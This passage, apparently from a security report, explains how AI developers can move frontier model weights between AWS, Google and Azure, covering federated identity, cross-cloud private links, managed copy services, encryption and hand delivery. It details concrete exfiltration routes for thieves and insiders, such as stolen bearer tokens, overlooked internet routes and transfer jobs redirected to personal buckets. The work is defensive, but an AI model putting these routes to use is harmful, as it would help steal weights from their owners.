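Most of the documented mistakes involve GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs when developers change their code. Security researchers at Datadog found AWS roles that trusted GitHub but had no subject condition, so a job in any GitHub account could use them. A company that starts its checkpoint transfers from GitHub could make this mistake in both clouds.

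Setup guides are part of the problem. *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, by the cloud security company Wiz, compares the instructions that software vendors give customers for connecting to AWS. It records whether each guide recommends an audience or subject condition with a value unique to the customer. GitHub's guide gives every customer the same audience, `sts.amazonaws.com`, so that condition cannot distinguish one customer from another. The comparison covers instructions, not deployed policies, so it doesn't measure how many companies are exposed.

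Names are another weak point, because a stranger can claim a GitHub organisation's old name, just as they can claim the name of a deleted bucket. GitLab had a related problem with the paths of deleted projects until June 2026, when it stopped issuing tokens for a recreated path if it had issued them for that path before. AWS recommends checking permanent ID numbers.

There does not seem to be a public count of misconfigured links between AWS and Google, or a public report of anyone stealing model weights through one. The GitHub cases show that engineers sometimes leave out the decisive condition, but not how often this happens when the files are as valuable as frontier model weights.

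### How a break-in spreads

Even a perfect trust policy depends on the cloud that issues the proof of identity. Google can verify that AWS issued the proof for the copying role, but not whether the person using that role is an engineer or someone who stole access to it.

A thief who gains control of an administrator's login in the company's AWS account can start a new machine, attach the copying role to it and request a token. The account, role and audience are all correct, so Google issues a credential even though the thief never stole a Google password or key. If the company also checks the machine or its private network, the thief has to work from the approved machine, which the administrator's login may well allow. AWS staff who could misuse its signing system could produce a valid token without touching the company's account.

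A stored key doesn't fully avoid this, since an AWS administrator can often read a key from the machine that uses it. But the company can keep the key in a separate vault or release it only during a transfer. With federation, the thief can obtain a new credential at any time while the break-in lasts. To stop the thief, the company has to repair the AWS account and also remove the trust at Google. It may also have to wait for credentials Google has already issued to expire.

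The damage from a break-in depends on what the role can do in the other cloud. If the AWS job can only add files to the Google bucket, an attacker who breaks in at AWS cannot use that role to read the copies at Google. If a Google job fetches checkpoints from AWS instead, AWS must give a Google identity permission to read them. A break-in at Google could then expose everything that identity can read at AWS, perhaps including unreleased models. A company that trains on AWS is therefore safer pushing files to Google with write-only permission.

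The choice matters more with six hosts, because a thief who controls an AWS role that all six trust can obtain credentials at every one. Using a separate role for each host limits what a thief can get with one stolen role, but not what can be taken through an administrator who controls all six. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine is running, is stronger proof because an administrator's login is not enough to produce it.

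### Credentials that work for anyone who holds them

Federation checks a job's identity only during the token exchange. The access token Google returns always has the type "Bearer", according to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the token service. A bearer token works for whoever presents it. Google does not repeat the identity check when the token is used, so a thief who copies it from the job's memory can use it too.

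A short lifetime limits this danger, but less than it might seem. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could download

10 gigabits per second ÷ 8 × 3,600 seconds = 4,500 gigabytes, or 4.5 TB,

in an hour. That is more than twice the 2 TB of weights in the trillion-parameter example. An expiry time prevents the thief from returning next month, but an hour is long enough to take the whole model if the token permits reading.

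Each of the three large providers also offers a way to grant access to storage without any exchange:

- An AWS presigned URL is a web address with a signature in it. It permits a particular action, such as downloading one file, until it expires. The limit is seven days, or less if the credentials that signed it expire sooner.
- An Azure shared access signature is a similar addition to a web address, but it can cover a whole container or storage account. If the company signs it with the storage account's key, it can last for years.
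- A Google HMAC key is an ID and secret for Google's storage, which many programs written for Amazon's storage can also use. It lasts until somebody disables it.

Presigned addresses are convenient for moving files between clouds, because a job on Google can use one to download a checkpoint from AWS without having an AWS identity. But anyone else who obtains the address can do the same. AWS treats the request as coming from whoever signed the address, so it doesn't check the downloader against the conditions in the trust policy.

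Microsoft disclosed such a leak in September 2023. An employee working on open-source AI models had posted on GitHub a storage address containing a shared access signature with excessive permissions. The address alone granted access to internal data, including backups of two former employees' workstations, so an attacker would not have needed to break into Microsoft's identity system.

AWS applies the bucket's policies to presigned requests, so a bucket that accepts requests only from the company's private network will still reject a presigned request from a thief elsewhere on the internet. It will also reject requests from the company's job on Google, unless that job's traffic reaches AWS by a route the policy allows.

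## Private network links between clouds

A bucket that accepts requests only from the company's own network can still receive a checkpoint from another cloud if a private link joins the two clouds. Cloud providers rent out these links, called cross-cloud interconnects, which bypass the public internet. A link controls only the route that data takes, so the company also needs policies in the receiving cloud to control who sends data, which files they send and which bucket receives them.

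### How a company sets up a link

Companies used to build these connections themselves with physical cables, rented ports and hand-configured routers, which could take months. *AWS and Google Cloud collaborate to simplify multicloud networking* (Enns and Kennedy, 2025) announced a joint service to replace this work. AWS calls its half AWS Interconnect - multicloud, and Google calls its half Partner Cross-Cloud Interconnect for AWS. The two providers have already installed the cables and routers, so a customer only has to reserve capacity.

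AWS demonstrates the set-up with one network in each cloud:

1. In the AWS console, an engineer selects Google Cloud, a region in each cloud and a bandwidth, and enters the ID of the company's Google project. The engineer also chooses a Direct Connect gateway, the object on the AWS side to which the link attaches.
2. AWS returns an activation key.
3. At Google, the engineer uses the key to create a "transport", which is Google's half of the link, and lists the address ranges that Google should advertise to AWS.
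4. The engineer joins the transport's network to the company's own Google network, a step called peering.
5. Back on AWS, the engineer connects the company's network to the Direct Connect gateway and adds a route that sends traffic for Google's addresses over the link.

The engineer can also start the setup from Google. AWS's routers use the advertised address ranges to determine which addresses they can reach through the link. The demonstration advertises one range, `10.156.0.0/20`, which covers 4,096 private addresses. The two networks must use different address ranges and the same maximum packet size, or some data will be lost without warning.

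The gateway used on the AWS side affects how many machines can use the link. A virtual private gateway connects a single network, while a Transit Gateway can connect many networks in one region. Cloud WAN, AWS's global networking service, can connect networks from any region. A virtual private gateway is the safest of the three for a link that carries weights because it gives the fewest networks access.

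The activation key shows that somebody with access to each cloud agreed to the connection, but the steps in AWS's guide do not include a check that both ends belong to the same company. An insider with permission to create links could probably enter the ID of a personal Google project and build a private link to it. The link might not add to the AWS bill, because AWS (2026) offers one free 500 Mbps link per region to each fully launched provider, which it estimates can move about 160 TB a month. The company should let only a few network engineers create links.

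If the company uses VPC Service Controls at Google, it also has to add ingress and egress rules for the link's service account, according to Google Cloud. These rules appear to cover only the creation of the link. They don't determine which buckets the company's jobs can reach afterwards.

AWS and the other provider create four independent paths for each link, spread over at least two buildings. According to AWS, traffic keeps flowing even if two failures happen at the same time while one router is down for maintenance. This redundancy helps confinement indirectly, because an engineer who loses the link might be tempted to reopen an internet route.

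### Speeds and availability in December 2026

AWS (2026) declared the link to Google generally available on 13 April, so customers can use it for production work. Oracle's link followed on 29 July, according to Classmethod's *AWS Interconnect* (2026). AWS (2026) opened a public preview with Azure on 31 August. Google then started a preview of its own link to Azure, which the trade publication ServerNews reported in November in *Google добавила в Cross-Cloud Interconnect поддержку Microsoft Azure*.

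| Link | Latest announced status | Regions at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AWS and Google | Generally available | Five pairs, three in the US and two in Europe |
| AWS and Oracle | Generally available | One pair, both in northern Virginia |
| AWS and Azure | Public preview | Four AWS regions |
| Google and Azure | Preview | Three Google regions |

Google Cloud offers speeds from 1 to 100 Gbps on its link with AWS. The link between AWS and Azure is in preview and limited to 1 Gbps, though Microsoft promises up to 100 Gbps at general availability. Oracle charges for the capacity a customer reserves and adds no fee for transferring data.

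The Azure preview is currently a poor choice for transferring weights. AWS allows each customer one preview link per region and will delete all preview links before the full launch. During the earlier preview with Google, AWS (2026) advised customers not to send production traffic over the link. Microsoft's preview also doesn't support connections across regions, so the storage has to be near where the two providers' networks meet.

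Google still sells an older product, Cross-Cloud Interconnect, which connects to AWS, Azure, Oracle and Alibaba. The customer orders physical capacity in steps of 10 or 100 Gbps, waits one to four weeks, and must arrange its own backup connections. For very large transfers, Google Cloud says its Cloud Interconnect family now supports 400 Gbps circuits and up to 3.2 Tbps in a single connection.

Smaller hosts are further behind in adopting the newer links. AWS and Google have published the specification, so any provider can adopt it. Google plans a preview with CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's hosts. The announcements do not mention Nscale or Lambda, from which Anthropic has agreed to rent GPUs. To connect to hosts like these, a developer may have to arrange its own cables or use an encrypted connection over the internet.

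### What MACsec encrypts

The newer links use MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic on one physical connection between two devices. On a link from AWS to Google, the devices are edge routers, the last in AWS's network and the first in Google's. The AWS router encrypts each packet before sending it, and the Google router decrypts it on arrival. According to AWS's preview guide, the routers carry customer traffic only while the encryption is active. If encryption fails, the transfer should therefore stop without exposing the data.

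MACsec protects the data from anyone who taps the cable in the building where the two networks meet, but not from AWS or Google, whose routers handle the traffic before encryption or after decryption. Each provider also manages encryption on the rest of its own network, and AWS advises customers to check that both providers' encryption meets their requirements.

In AWS's demonstration, a machine at Google fetches a greeting from a small web server on AWS. The server uses plain HTTP, which has no encryption of its own, so staff who control either edge router could read the greeting. An upload to a bucket normally uses HTTPS, which encrypts the data from the job to the storage service, so the routers in between cannot read it. But Google's storage service decrypts the upload when it arrives, so to keep the contents from Google as well, the company has to encrypt the checkpoint before sending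 it.

Google's older links need more care because Google Cloud's *Cross-Cloud Interconnect overview* presents MACsec as a feature customers can use, whereas the newer links include it without configuration.

### What a thief can do with the link alone

If the company adds a private link from AWS to Google but changes nothing else, a thief who has taken over the copying job on AWS can send the checkpoint over the internet, because the AWS network still has a route there.

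The link itself may offer a second way out. If the company has made Google's storage reachable through it, the thief can upload the weights to a bucket in a personal Google account. All Google customers share the same storage hostname, and the link forwards packets by address, regardless of which bucket they are for. MACsec does not prevent this, because it encrypts all traffic on the link, including the stolen copy.

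The company may not notice a second copy of the model crossing the link. AWS reports delays, lost packets and how much of the link's capacity is in use, but these measurements do not identify the files or buckets involved. AWS also charges by the hour for reserved capacity, so the second copy would not raise the cost of the link.

The link becomes much more useful if the company blocks every other route out of its AWS network. All traffic to Google then has to enter through the company's own Google network, where Google can check which bucket each request is for. AWS cannot look up who owns a Google bucket, but in this arrangement it only has to enforce a routing table.

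### From AWS to Google

Google reserves four addresses, `199.36.153.4` to `199.36.153.7`, for private access to the services that work with VPC Service Controls. They share the name `restricted.googleapis.com`. To send uploads through them, the company would:

1. Run the copying job in an AWS network that has no route to the internet.
2. Have Google advertise the four addresses over the link, as the range `199.36.153.4/30`.
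3. Change the AWS network's DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, so that `storage.googleapis.com` leads to those four.
4. Put the receiving bucket and the Google network where the link arrives inside one perimeter, and include Cloud Storage in the list of services that the perimeter protects.

The job's request now reaches Google through a network inside the perimeter. Google allows an upload to the serving bucket, which is also inside, if the job has write permission. An upload to the thief's bucket would cross the perimeter, so Google refuses it unless an egress rule allows it. This holds even if the thief uses credentials from a personal Google account.

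The arrangement also limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token. Because the job's traffic arrives from inside, the company no longer needs an ingress rule for it. If the company removes that rule and has no others, Google will reject a request for the bucket from an outside machine, even with a valid token.

| What the thief tries | With the link alone | With all four steps |
|---|---|---|
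| Upload over the internet | Succeeds | Fails, because there is no route |
| Upload over the link to the thief's own bucket | Succeeds if the link reaches Google's storage | Fails at Google's perimeter |
| Send the file to a company machine at Google that has internet access, and on from there | Succeeds if the thief can use that machine | Same, unless routes or firewalls block the way to it |
| Upload an unapproved checkpoint to the company's serving bucket | Succeeds | Succeeds |

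Google designed the restricted addresses partly for customers who connect their own data centres. The older Cross-Cloud Interconnect should work the same way, since it ends in the company's own Google network. Whether the newer link does is less certain, because it ends in a separate network that the company connects to its own by peering. Google Cloud's overview of the newer link does not explain whether the restricted addresses work across the peering connection, or whether Google treats the traffic as coming from inside the company's perimeter. The company should test this by trying to upload a harmless file to a bucket in an unrelated Google account, which should fail.

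If the newer link doesn't support this, the company can instead run its own receiving service in Google's cloud, which the job would reach over the link at a private address. Because the service would run inside the perimeter, Google would block it from writing to a bucket outside.

### From Google to AWS

Connecting from Google to AWS is simpler than the opposite direction. An AWS interface endpoint gives a service such as S3 a private address inside the customer's own network. In AWS's demonstration of the link, a machine at Google reaches a machine on AWS by the same kind of address, so it should be able to reach S3 this way too. The other type of S3 endpoint, the gateway endpoint, would not work because it serves only machines inside the AWS network.

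By default, an endpoint's policy allows access to any bucket, including a thief's. The company has to replace it with something like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "CheckpointUploadsOnly",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::serving-weights/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampleorgid",
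        "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The policy allows only uploads to one bucket. The `Principal` line matches everybody, but the two conditions require both the identity and the bucket to belong to the company's own AWS organisation. The policy would block a thief who used personal AWS credentials to write to a personal bucket, because the request would name the wrong bucket and fail both conditions.

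On the Google side, the company has to close the internet route, because VPC Service Controls does not block calls to AWS. A firewall can allow only the endpoint's private addresses. Filtering by address works well here because no other AWS customer uses those addresses. If the training network is inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter, Google will also block uploads to a thief's bucket on Google's own storage.

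The job also needs a private route to AWS's token service, where it exchanges a Google token for AWS credentials before uploading, so the company must add a second endpoint. The identity condition won't work on that endpoint, because the job has no AWS identity until the exchange is complete. The endpoint's policy can instead restrict which role the job requests.

Finally, the company can make the receiving bucket refuse any request, presigned or not, that doesn't come through an approved endpoint. The machines that serve the model also read from the bucket, so the company must approve their endpoints too.

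### An Azure endpoint leads to one storage account

Microsoft says its interconnect extends to Azure Private Link, the service that gives Azure resources private addresses. A private endpoint for Azure storage leads to a single storage account, whereas Google's restricted addresses and AWS's S3 endpoint each lead to a service shared by many customers. A thief on AWS who can reach only the company's Azure endpoint therefore can't upload to a different account, whatever credentials they have.

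This removes one policy that an engineer could get wrong. The company still has to close the internet route at AWS and turn off public access to the storage account. It also has to control who can create private endpoints in its Azure network, since a new one could lead to someone else's account.

### Where the arrangement fails

The most likely failure is an internet route that somebody overlooked or added later. For example, an engineer might attach a NAT gateway, which gives private machines internet access, so that a test machine can download software. The copying job may then be able to use the gateway too. The DNS change does not prevent this, because a thief can connect directly to one of Google's public addresses without looking up the name. A thief might also read the checkpoint from another network, so the original bucket should allow reads only from the network where the copying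 job runs.

Route advertisements can also be too broad. Google has a second set of private addresses, `199.36.153.8/30`, that also gives access to services VPC Service Controls doesn't support. Advertising `199.36.153.0/28` would include both sets. Advertising the company's whole Google network is worse, because the job on AWS could then try to reach every machine in it, including any that can pass the file on to the internet. The link can accept up to 1,000 IPv4 ranges from Google, according to AWS's preview guide, but that limit does little to confine the weights because one range can cover millions of addresses.

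A dedicated network at each end avoids most of this. At AWS, for example, the company could create a small network that contains only the S3 and token endpoints, so nothing else is reachable. Larger companies that need a Transit Gateway can divide traffic into segments and send it through AWS Network Firewall, which AWS suggests for inspecting traffic between clouds. The firewall still couldn't read the contents of encrypted uploads unless the company also let it decrypt them.

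An administrator who can edit the S3 endpoint can deliberately undo the design with a single command that restores the policy allowing access to every bucket. The company can use an AWS service control policy to reserve such changes for one closely guarded role, though these policies do not restrict the organisation's management account. Google's perimeters are harder for a project administrator to change, because the company normally manages them at the organisation level.

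Even when the controls are divided between two clouds, a thief needs an administrator only in the sending one. When a checkpoint moves from AWS to Google, an AWS administrator can add an internet route and send the file out without passing through Google's perimeter. A Google administrator can do the same when the checkpoint moves the other way. The company therefore has to restrict changes to routes, gateways and firewalls in the sending cloud as strictly as changes to policies in the receiving one.

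Some companies might prefer to disable the link between transfers. Google Cloud's *Partner Cross-Cloud Interconnect provisioning overview* says that customers can enable, disable or resize the link from either side. An administrator in either cloud may therefore be able to turn it back on, so the company would need to restrict that permission and monitor its use in both clouds.

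## Services that copy data from one cloud to another

Google's Storage Transfer Service, AWS DataSync and Azure Storage Mover can copy a checkpoint from one cloud's storage to another's, usually on machines that the provider runs. This saves a company the engineering work of running its own copying job, but the checkpoint no longer has to pass through the company's network, so the firewalls and routes there may not protect it. The company has to give the service access to its buckets and control who can set up transfers.

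### A copy job on Google's service

Suppose the company has trained a model on AWS and wants Google's service to fetch it. Google Cloud's *Transfer from Amazon S3 to Cloud Storage* describes the process:

1. An engineer with permission to create transfer jobs names the AWS bucket to copy from and the Google bucket to copy to.
2. The engineer supplies an AWS access key, or names an AWS role that Google can use through federation.
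3. The engineer chooses the files. The job can copy the whole bucket, filter files by path or date, or follow a list of exact files.
4. The engineer sets a schedule. The job can run once, repeat with no end date, or watch the AWS bucket and copy each new file as it appears.
5. The engineer picks a network route and decides whether to turn on logging.
6. Google's machines read the files from AWS and write them to the Google bucket.

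Google's machines normally act as a service agent, a service account that Google creates for the service in the company's project. The AWS role should trust only that account. Google Cloud's *Configure access to a source* suggests giving the role AWS's ready-made `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess` policy, but this allows reading every bucket in the AWS account. It also gives a narrower policy that permits only listing and reading one bucket, which is safer for weights.

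The company has four main network routes to choose from:

- The public internet, with the traffic encrypted by TLS 1.3.
- A private network that Google manages. Google Cloud's *Transfer over a Google-managed private network* warns that all customers' jobs share its capacity, so large files may slow down at busy times.
- The company's own private link, an option that Google Cloud's *Storage Transfer Service release notes* date to 2 December 2025.
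- Amazon CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, which can cost less than reading directly from the bucket. It is a poor choice for weights because it puts another address in front of the bucket for the company to secure.

On every route, Google handles the checkpoint in readable form unless the company encrypted it first.

If the Google bucket already has a file of the same name, the job can compare checksums or ETags, which are labels that identify a version of a file, and overwrite the file only if they differ. But an ETag is not always a hash of the contents, particularly for large files uploaded in parts. The company should calculate its own hash before the transfer and compare it with the copy's hash afterwards. Even a perfect check by the service would miss changes made to the source before the transfer, because it only compares the copy with the source.

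Google records what happened to each file only if the engineer turns logging on. It also warns customers to keep sensitive information out of job names, because Google may send those names to internal systems outside the customer's project. A job name therefore shouldn't include the name of an unreleased model.

### DataSync, Storage Mover and AzCopy

The other services are broadly similar. The company itself runs AzCopy, Microsoft's command-line copying tool, but Azure's storage servers fetch the data when the tool copies from AWS.

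| Service | Who starts a copy | Whose machines move the data | What reads the source | Where the log is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage Transfer Service | Anyone who can create jobs in the Google project | Google's | An AWS key or federated role | Google's Cloud Logging, if turned on |
| DataSync | Anyone who can create or start a task in the AWS account | AWS's, or the company's if it installs an agent | An AWS role for S3, or a stored key for Google | AWS's CloudWatch, if turned on |
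| Storage Mover | An Azure user with the right role | Microsoft's | A connector to the AWS account | Azure Monitor and Log Analytics |
| AzCopy, from AWS to Azure | Whoever runs the command | Azure's | An AWS access key | A file on the machine that ran the command |

DataSync is the only one of the four services that can copy a checkpoint out of its own provider's cloud and into a competitor's storage. Each task copies data from a source to a destination, and AWS allows a Google bucket to be either. Since May 2025, according to AWS (2025), DataSync's Enhanced mode has been able to copy between S3 and storage at Google, Azure or Oracle without an agent, the software that a customer installs on its own machine to move the data. The older Basic mode still needs an agent.

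DataSync connects to Google's storage through the Amazon S3 API. This requires an HMAC key, a stored secret that the customer has to guard and replace. DataSync compares checksums of the files it transfers unless the customer turns this off.

Storage Mover only moves data into Azure. Microsoft says the service encrypts transfers and that customers moved petabytes from AWS during the preview, so it can easily handle a checkpoint of a few terabytes. Encrypted traffic can still cross the public internet, so the company should confirm the route before using the service for weights.

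Storage Mover reaches AWS through a multicloud connector, part of Microsoft's Azure Arc management service. The connector finds the customer's S3 buckets and lists them in Azure. If the customer connects the account where it trains models, Azure administrators may see the names of buckets unrelated to the transfer. Connecting a separate AWS account that contains only the checkpoint for delivery would avoid this and limit the damage if somebody misused the connector.

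AzCopy has weaker checks. By default, it compares each file's length at the source and destination, which catches an interrupted copy but not an altered one. It also gives Azure a presigned URL for each file in S3, and anyone else who obtained that URL could use it to download the file.

### Pulling and pushing

A copying service can run in the receiving cloud and pull data from the sending one, or run in the sending cloud and push data to the receiving one. Where the service runs determines which of the company's perimeters has to allow a request from outside.

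| Copy | What the sending cloud must allow | What the receiving cloud must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Google's service pulls from AWS | Reads from Google's machines | Writes by the service agent, with no exception if its project is inside the bucket's perimeter |
| DataSync pulls from Google | Reads from AWS's machines with an HMAC key | Writes by DataSync's AWS role |
| DataSync pushes to Google | Reads by DataSync's AWS role | Writes from AWS's machines with an HMAC key |
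| Storage Mover or AzCopy pulls from AWS | Reads from Microsoft's machines | Writes to the Azure storage account |

A DataSync task may also need an exception on the AWS side. Without an agent, DataSync runs on AWS's machines, so a bucket that accepts requests only from the company's private network could reject DataSync's.

Pushing is normally safer for the original bucket, because the receiving cloud needs no permission to read it. DataSync weakens this advantage by using a stored key. It may also need permission to read or list files at Google to check what it has written.

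A worse problem with agentless pushing is that the data doesn't travel through the company's training network. Even if the company has removed every internet route from that network, someone who can create a DataSync task could send a checkpoint from AWS to a personal Google bucket over AWS's own connections, bypassing the company's firewall. Installing an agent avoids this if the company also blocks agentless tasks.

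For a company that trains on AWS, serves from Google and wants a managed service, the better choice is probably to have Google pull the weights with a federated role, as long as that role can read only a small bucket reserved for deliveries. The company would copy an approved checkpoint there and delete it after the transfer. A break-in at Google could then expose the checkpoint being delivered, but not the training data or any unreleased models.

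### Addresses that every customer shares

If the AWS bucket accepts requests only from the company's network, it will refuse requests from Google's machines. Google Cloud tells customers to add the transfer service's address ranges to their list of allowed addresses. It publishes the ranges in a file, waits at least seven days before using a new range, and recommends checking the file weekly. Google publishes one list for the whole service, so all customers evidently share the same addresses.

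Suppose a thief has stolen a long-lived AWS access key that can read the bucket. Until the company adds the exception, the key doesn't work from outside the company's network. Once the exception is in place, the thief can open a Google account and create a transfer job that uses the stolen key to copy the company's bucket to a personal one. The request reaches AWS from an allowed address, so AWS returns the checkpoint.

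A careless policy that lets anyone read the bucket from Google's addresses could be worse, because another Google customer could create a transfer job with a key from an unrelated AWS account, without first stealing anything from the company.

The company can fix this by admitting the addresses for one role only. In the policy below, `192.0.2.0/24` stands for Google's published ranges:

```json
{
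  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyTransferRoleFromOutside",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::trained-weights/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0123456789abcdef0",
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/checkpoint-transfer"
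        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "TransferRoleOnlyFromGoogle",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::trained-weights/*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/checkpoint-transfer"
        },
        "NotIpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": ["192.0.2.0/24"]}
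      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement denies any read from outside the company's private network unless the transfer role makes it. The second denies requests from the transfer role unless they come from Google's addresses. The stolen key belongs to a different identity, so the first statement blocks it.

The role also needs a trust policy that names the service agent's permanent ID number under `accounts.google.com:sub`. Each Google project has its own service agent, so a job in the thief's project can't use the company's role. An access key lacks this protection because it works for any job that presents it.

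A company with its own private link may be able to avoid the exception. Google's service can read S3 over that link at a private address, so the company can keep blocking all requests to the bucket from outside its network. Google's managed private network also keeps traffic off the public internet, but it is less useful because all customers' jobs share it.

At the Google end, Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls for cloud object storage transfers* gives three ways to admit the service to a perimeter:

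- Put the project that runs the transfer jobs in the same perimeter as the bucket.
- Connect two perimeters with a bridge.
- Add the service's account to an access level, a rule that admits requests meeting certain conditions.

None of these has to allow access from a shared address. Google considers the single perimeter the easiest to manage, and it is probably also the safest, because it can restrict where the service writes.

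The same question arises with DataSync inside AWS. The company's role has to trust DataSync, which many AWS customers use, so AWS recommends adding the conditions `aws:SourceAccount` and `aws:SourceArn`. These restrict the role to DataSync resources in the company's own account.

### Who can name a new destination

A trust policy for Google's service identifies a project, but not a particular job. Anyone who can create jobs in that project can therefore use the AWS role for a new purpose. An insider could take a checkpoint like this:

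1. The insider creates a bucket in a personal Google account and lets the company's service agent write to it.
2. In the company's project, the insider creates a transfer job from the AWS bucket to the personal bucket, using the existing role.
3. AWS checks the service agent, the role and the address. All three are correct, so it returns the checkpoint.

If the transfer project is inside a perimeter that protects Cloud Storage, Google should refuse to write to the outside bucket. If the company instead leaves the project outside and admits the service through an access level, the perimeter protects the company's own bucket but does not stop the service from writing elsewhere.

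The company can also restrict the jobs themselves. Google Cloud's *Custom organization policy constraints* lists the fields of a transfer job that a company-wide rule can check, including the source bucket, the AWS role and the destination bucket. A rule for one approved route could look like this:

```yaml
name: organizations/123456789/customConstraints/custom.checkpointRoute
resourceTypes:
- storagetransfer.googleapis.com/TransferJob
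methodTypes:
- CREATE
- UPDATE
condition: >-
  resource.transferSpec.awsS3DataSource.bucketName == 'trained-weights' &&
  resource.transferSpec.awsS3DataSource.roleArn ==
  'arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/checkpoint-transfer' &&
  resource.transferSpec.gcsDataSink.bucketName == 'google-serving'
actionType: ALLOW
displayName: Approved checkpoint route
```

With this rule enforced on the transfer project, Google refuses to create any job there with a different source, role or destination. The rule still leaves several gaps:

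- It applies only to projects where the company enforces it. A thief with an AWS access key can create a job in a personal project, which is why the company also needs the federated role and the bucket policy.
- It identifies the destination by name, so it would still match if a stranger took the name of a deleted bucket.
- Google applies it when someone creates or changes a job. The company should look for older jobs too, especially any that copy new files automatically, because one of those could send out every later checkpoint.
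- It doesn't choose the files. An engineer could still deliver the wrong checkpoint along the approved route, so somebody has to approve individual jobs.

Google's sample rule requiring logging has a similar weakness. It applies only when a job is created, so an engineer could apparently create a job with logging on and turn it off later. Adding `UPDATE` to the rule should prevent this.

On AWS, the company can use a service control policy to stop everyone except one closely guarded role from creating or changing DataSync locations and tasks. Other engineers can be allowed to start existing tasks, whose source and destination are already set. AWS doesn't seem to offer a condition that checks the name or owner of a Google bucket, so the policy has to restrict who creates the task. In Azure, role-based access control can similarly limit who sets up Storage Mover jobs.

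AzCopy is harder to restrict this way because anyone can download it. A thief with a suitable AWS key can run it from a laptop and copy the weights to a personal Azure account, so the company has to protect them by restricting access to the AWS bucket and guarding its keys.

### A transfer host that the developer runs

The developer can instead run the copy on its own machine in either cloud. The machine can have a fixed address that no other customer uses and a route that leads only to the approved destination. If the machine pushes from AWS to Google, the AWS bucket needs no exception for an outside service, and the job can use a short-lived, write-only Google credential.

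A developer that copies weights through a machine it runs itself has to build what the managed services provide, including fast parallel copying, retries and logs. It must also keep the machine patched, because anyone who takes it over can read the checkpoint as it passes through. Still, a developer that moves a few very valuable files can justify more work per transfer than a company that moves millions of ordinary ones.

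As a compromise, customers can install Google Cloud's agents on their own machines, which Google says lets them control the network path and bandwidth. AWS's *Planning transfers to or from third-party cloud storage systems* says a DataSync agent can run on an AWS machine, or on a Google or Azure machine for transfers from those clouds. An agent in AWS reaches DataSync through an endpoint in the company's private network.

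The company's firewall then applies to the data, but the provider's service still controls what the agent copies. An insider who can create jobs could give the agent a new destination. If that destination is another Google bucket, a filter that can check only Google's shared storage hostname won't stop the copy. The company needs the restrictions on job creation as well as the firewall.

### Carrying the weights by hand

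A developer can avoid network transfers by carrying the weights on encrypted drives. In May 2025, OpenAI delivered a model in person to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, for its Venado supercomputer. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

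Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado and said that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Vox reports that the move happened in August, after scientists had used the model for a wide range of research. The briefcase account comes from Vox, which does not say whether OpenAI encrypted the weights.

Physical delivery suited Los Alamos because its computers aren't connected to the wider internet and the weights had a single destination. It required no exception to a cloud perimeter, and nobody could redirect the copy by editing a transfer job. But someone had to load the weights onto portable storage, and an insider with access to a machine that can do this could make a second copy without sending anything over the network.

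A courier might take a day to deliver a drive holding a 2 TB model, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 27 minutes. A developer could accept that delay for a model it releases every few months. Access is a harder problem, because a customer can't normally walk into a cloud provider's data centre and plug in a drive. Providers do lend storage devices that customers can load and ship, but the provider's staff then handle the device, and the developer has to repeat the process for every provider that will serve the model.

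The table assumes that the company has not encrypted the checkpoint before a network transfer, but has encrypted any drives it carries.

| Option | What it exposes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Storage Transfer Service over the internet | The checkpoint in readable form, and an AWS bucket open to Google's shared addresses | Google, anyone who can create jobs in the transfer project, and thieves with AWS keys if the exception is too broad |
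| Storage Transfer Service over the company's own link | The checkpoint in readable form | Google and anyone who can create jobs in the transfer project |
| DataSync without an agent, pushing to Google | The checkpoint in readable form, and a stored key to the Google bucket | AWS, Google, anyone who can create DataSync tasks, and anyone who steals the key |
| Storage Mover | The checkpoint in readable form, and a list of buckets in the connected AWS account | Microsoft, Azure administrators and anyone who can create transfer jobs |
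| AzCopy | The checkpoint in readable form, and an AWS access key on the machine that runs it | Microsoft, and anyone who takes over that machine |
| A transfer host the developer runs | The checkpoint in the host's memory, and a short-lived credential for the destination | Anyone who takes over the host, and the providers at both ends |
| Encrypted drives carried by hand | The drives, and the readable checkpoint where staff load and unload it | Couriers, who would also need the key, and staff at both ends |

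## Encrypting checkpoints and keeping the keys apart

The copying services at Google, AWS and Microsoft handle a checkpoint in readable form unless the company has encrypted it first. If the company encrypts the checkpoint inside the training cloud and controls the key separately, a thief who diverts the copy gets 2 TB of data that looks random and still needs the key. The key is only 32 bytes long, so the company has to decide where to keep it and which machines can use it.

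### How envelope encryption works

Envelope encryption uses a data key to encrypt the files and a master key to encrypt the data key. The master key stays inside a key service, such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) or Google's Cloud KMS. Programs send small pieces of data to the service to be encrypted or decrypted, and never receive the master key. AWS KMS accepts at most 4 KB per request, which is enough for a data key but far too little for a checkpoint.

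A transfer from AWS to Google could work like this:

1. An encrypting job, on an AWS network with no route to the internet, asks the key service for a fresh data key. It receives the key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key. The encrypted form is called the wrapped key.
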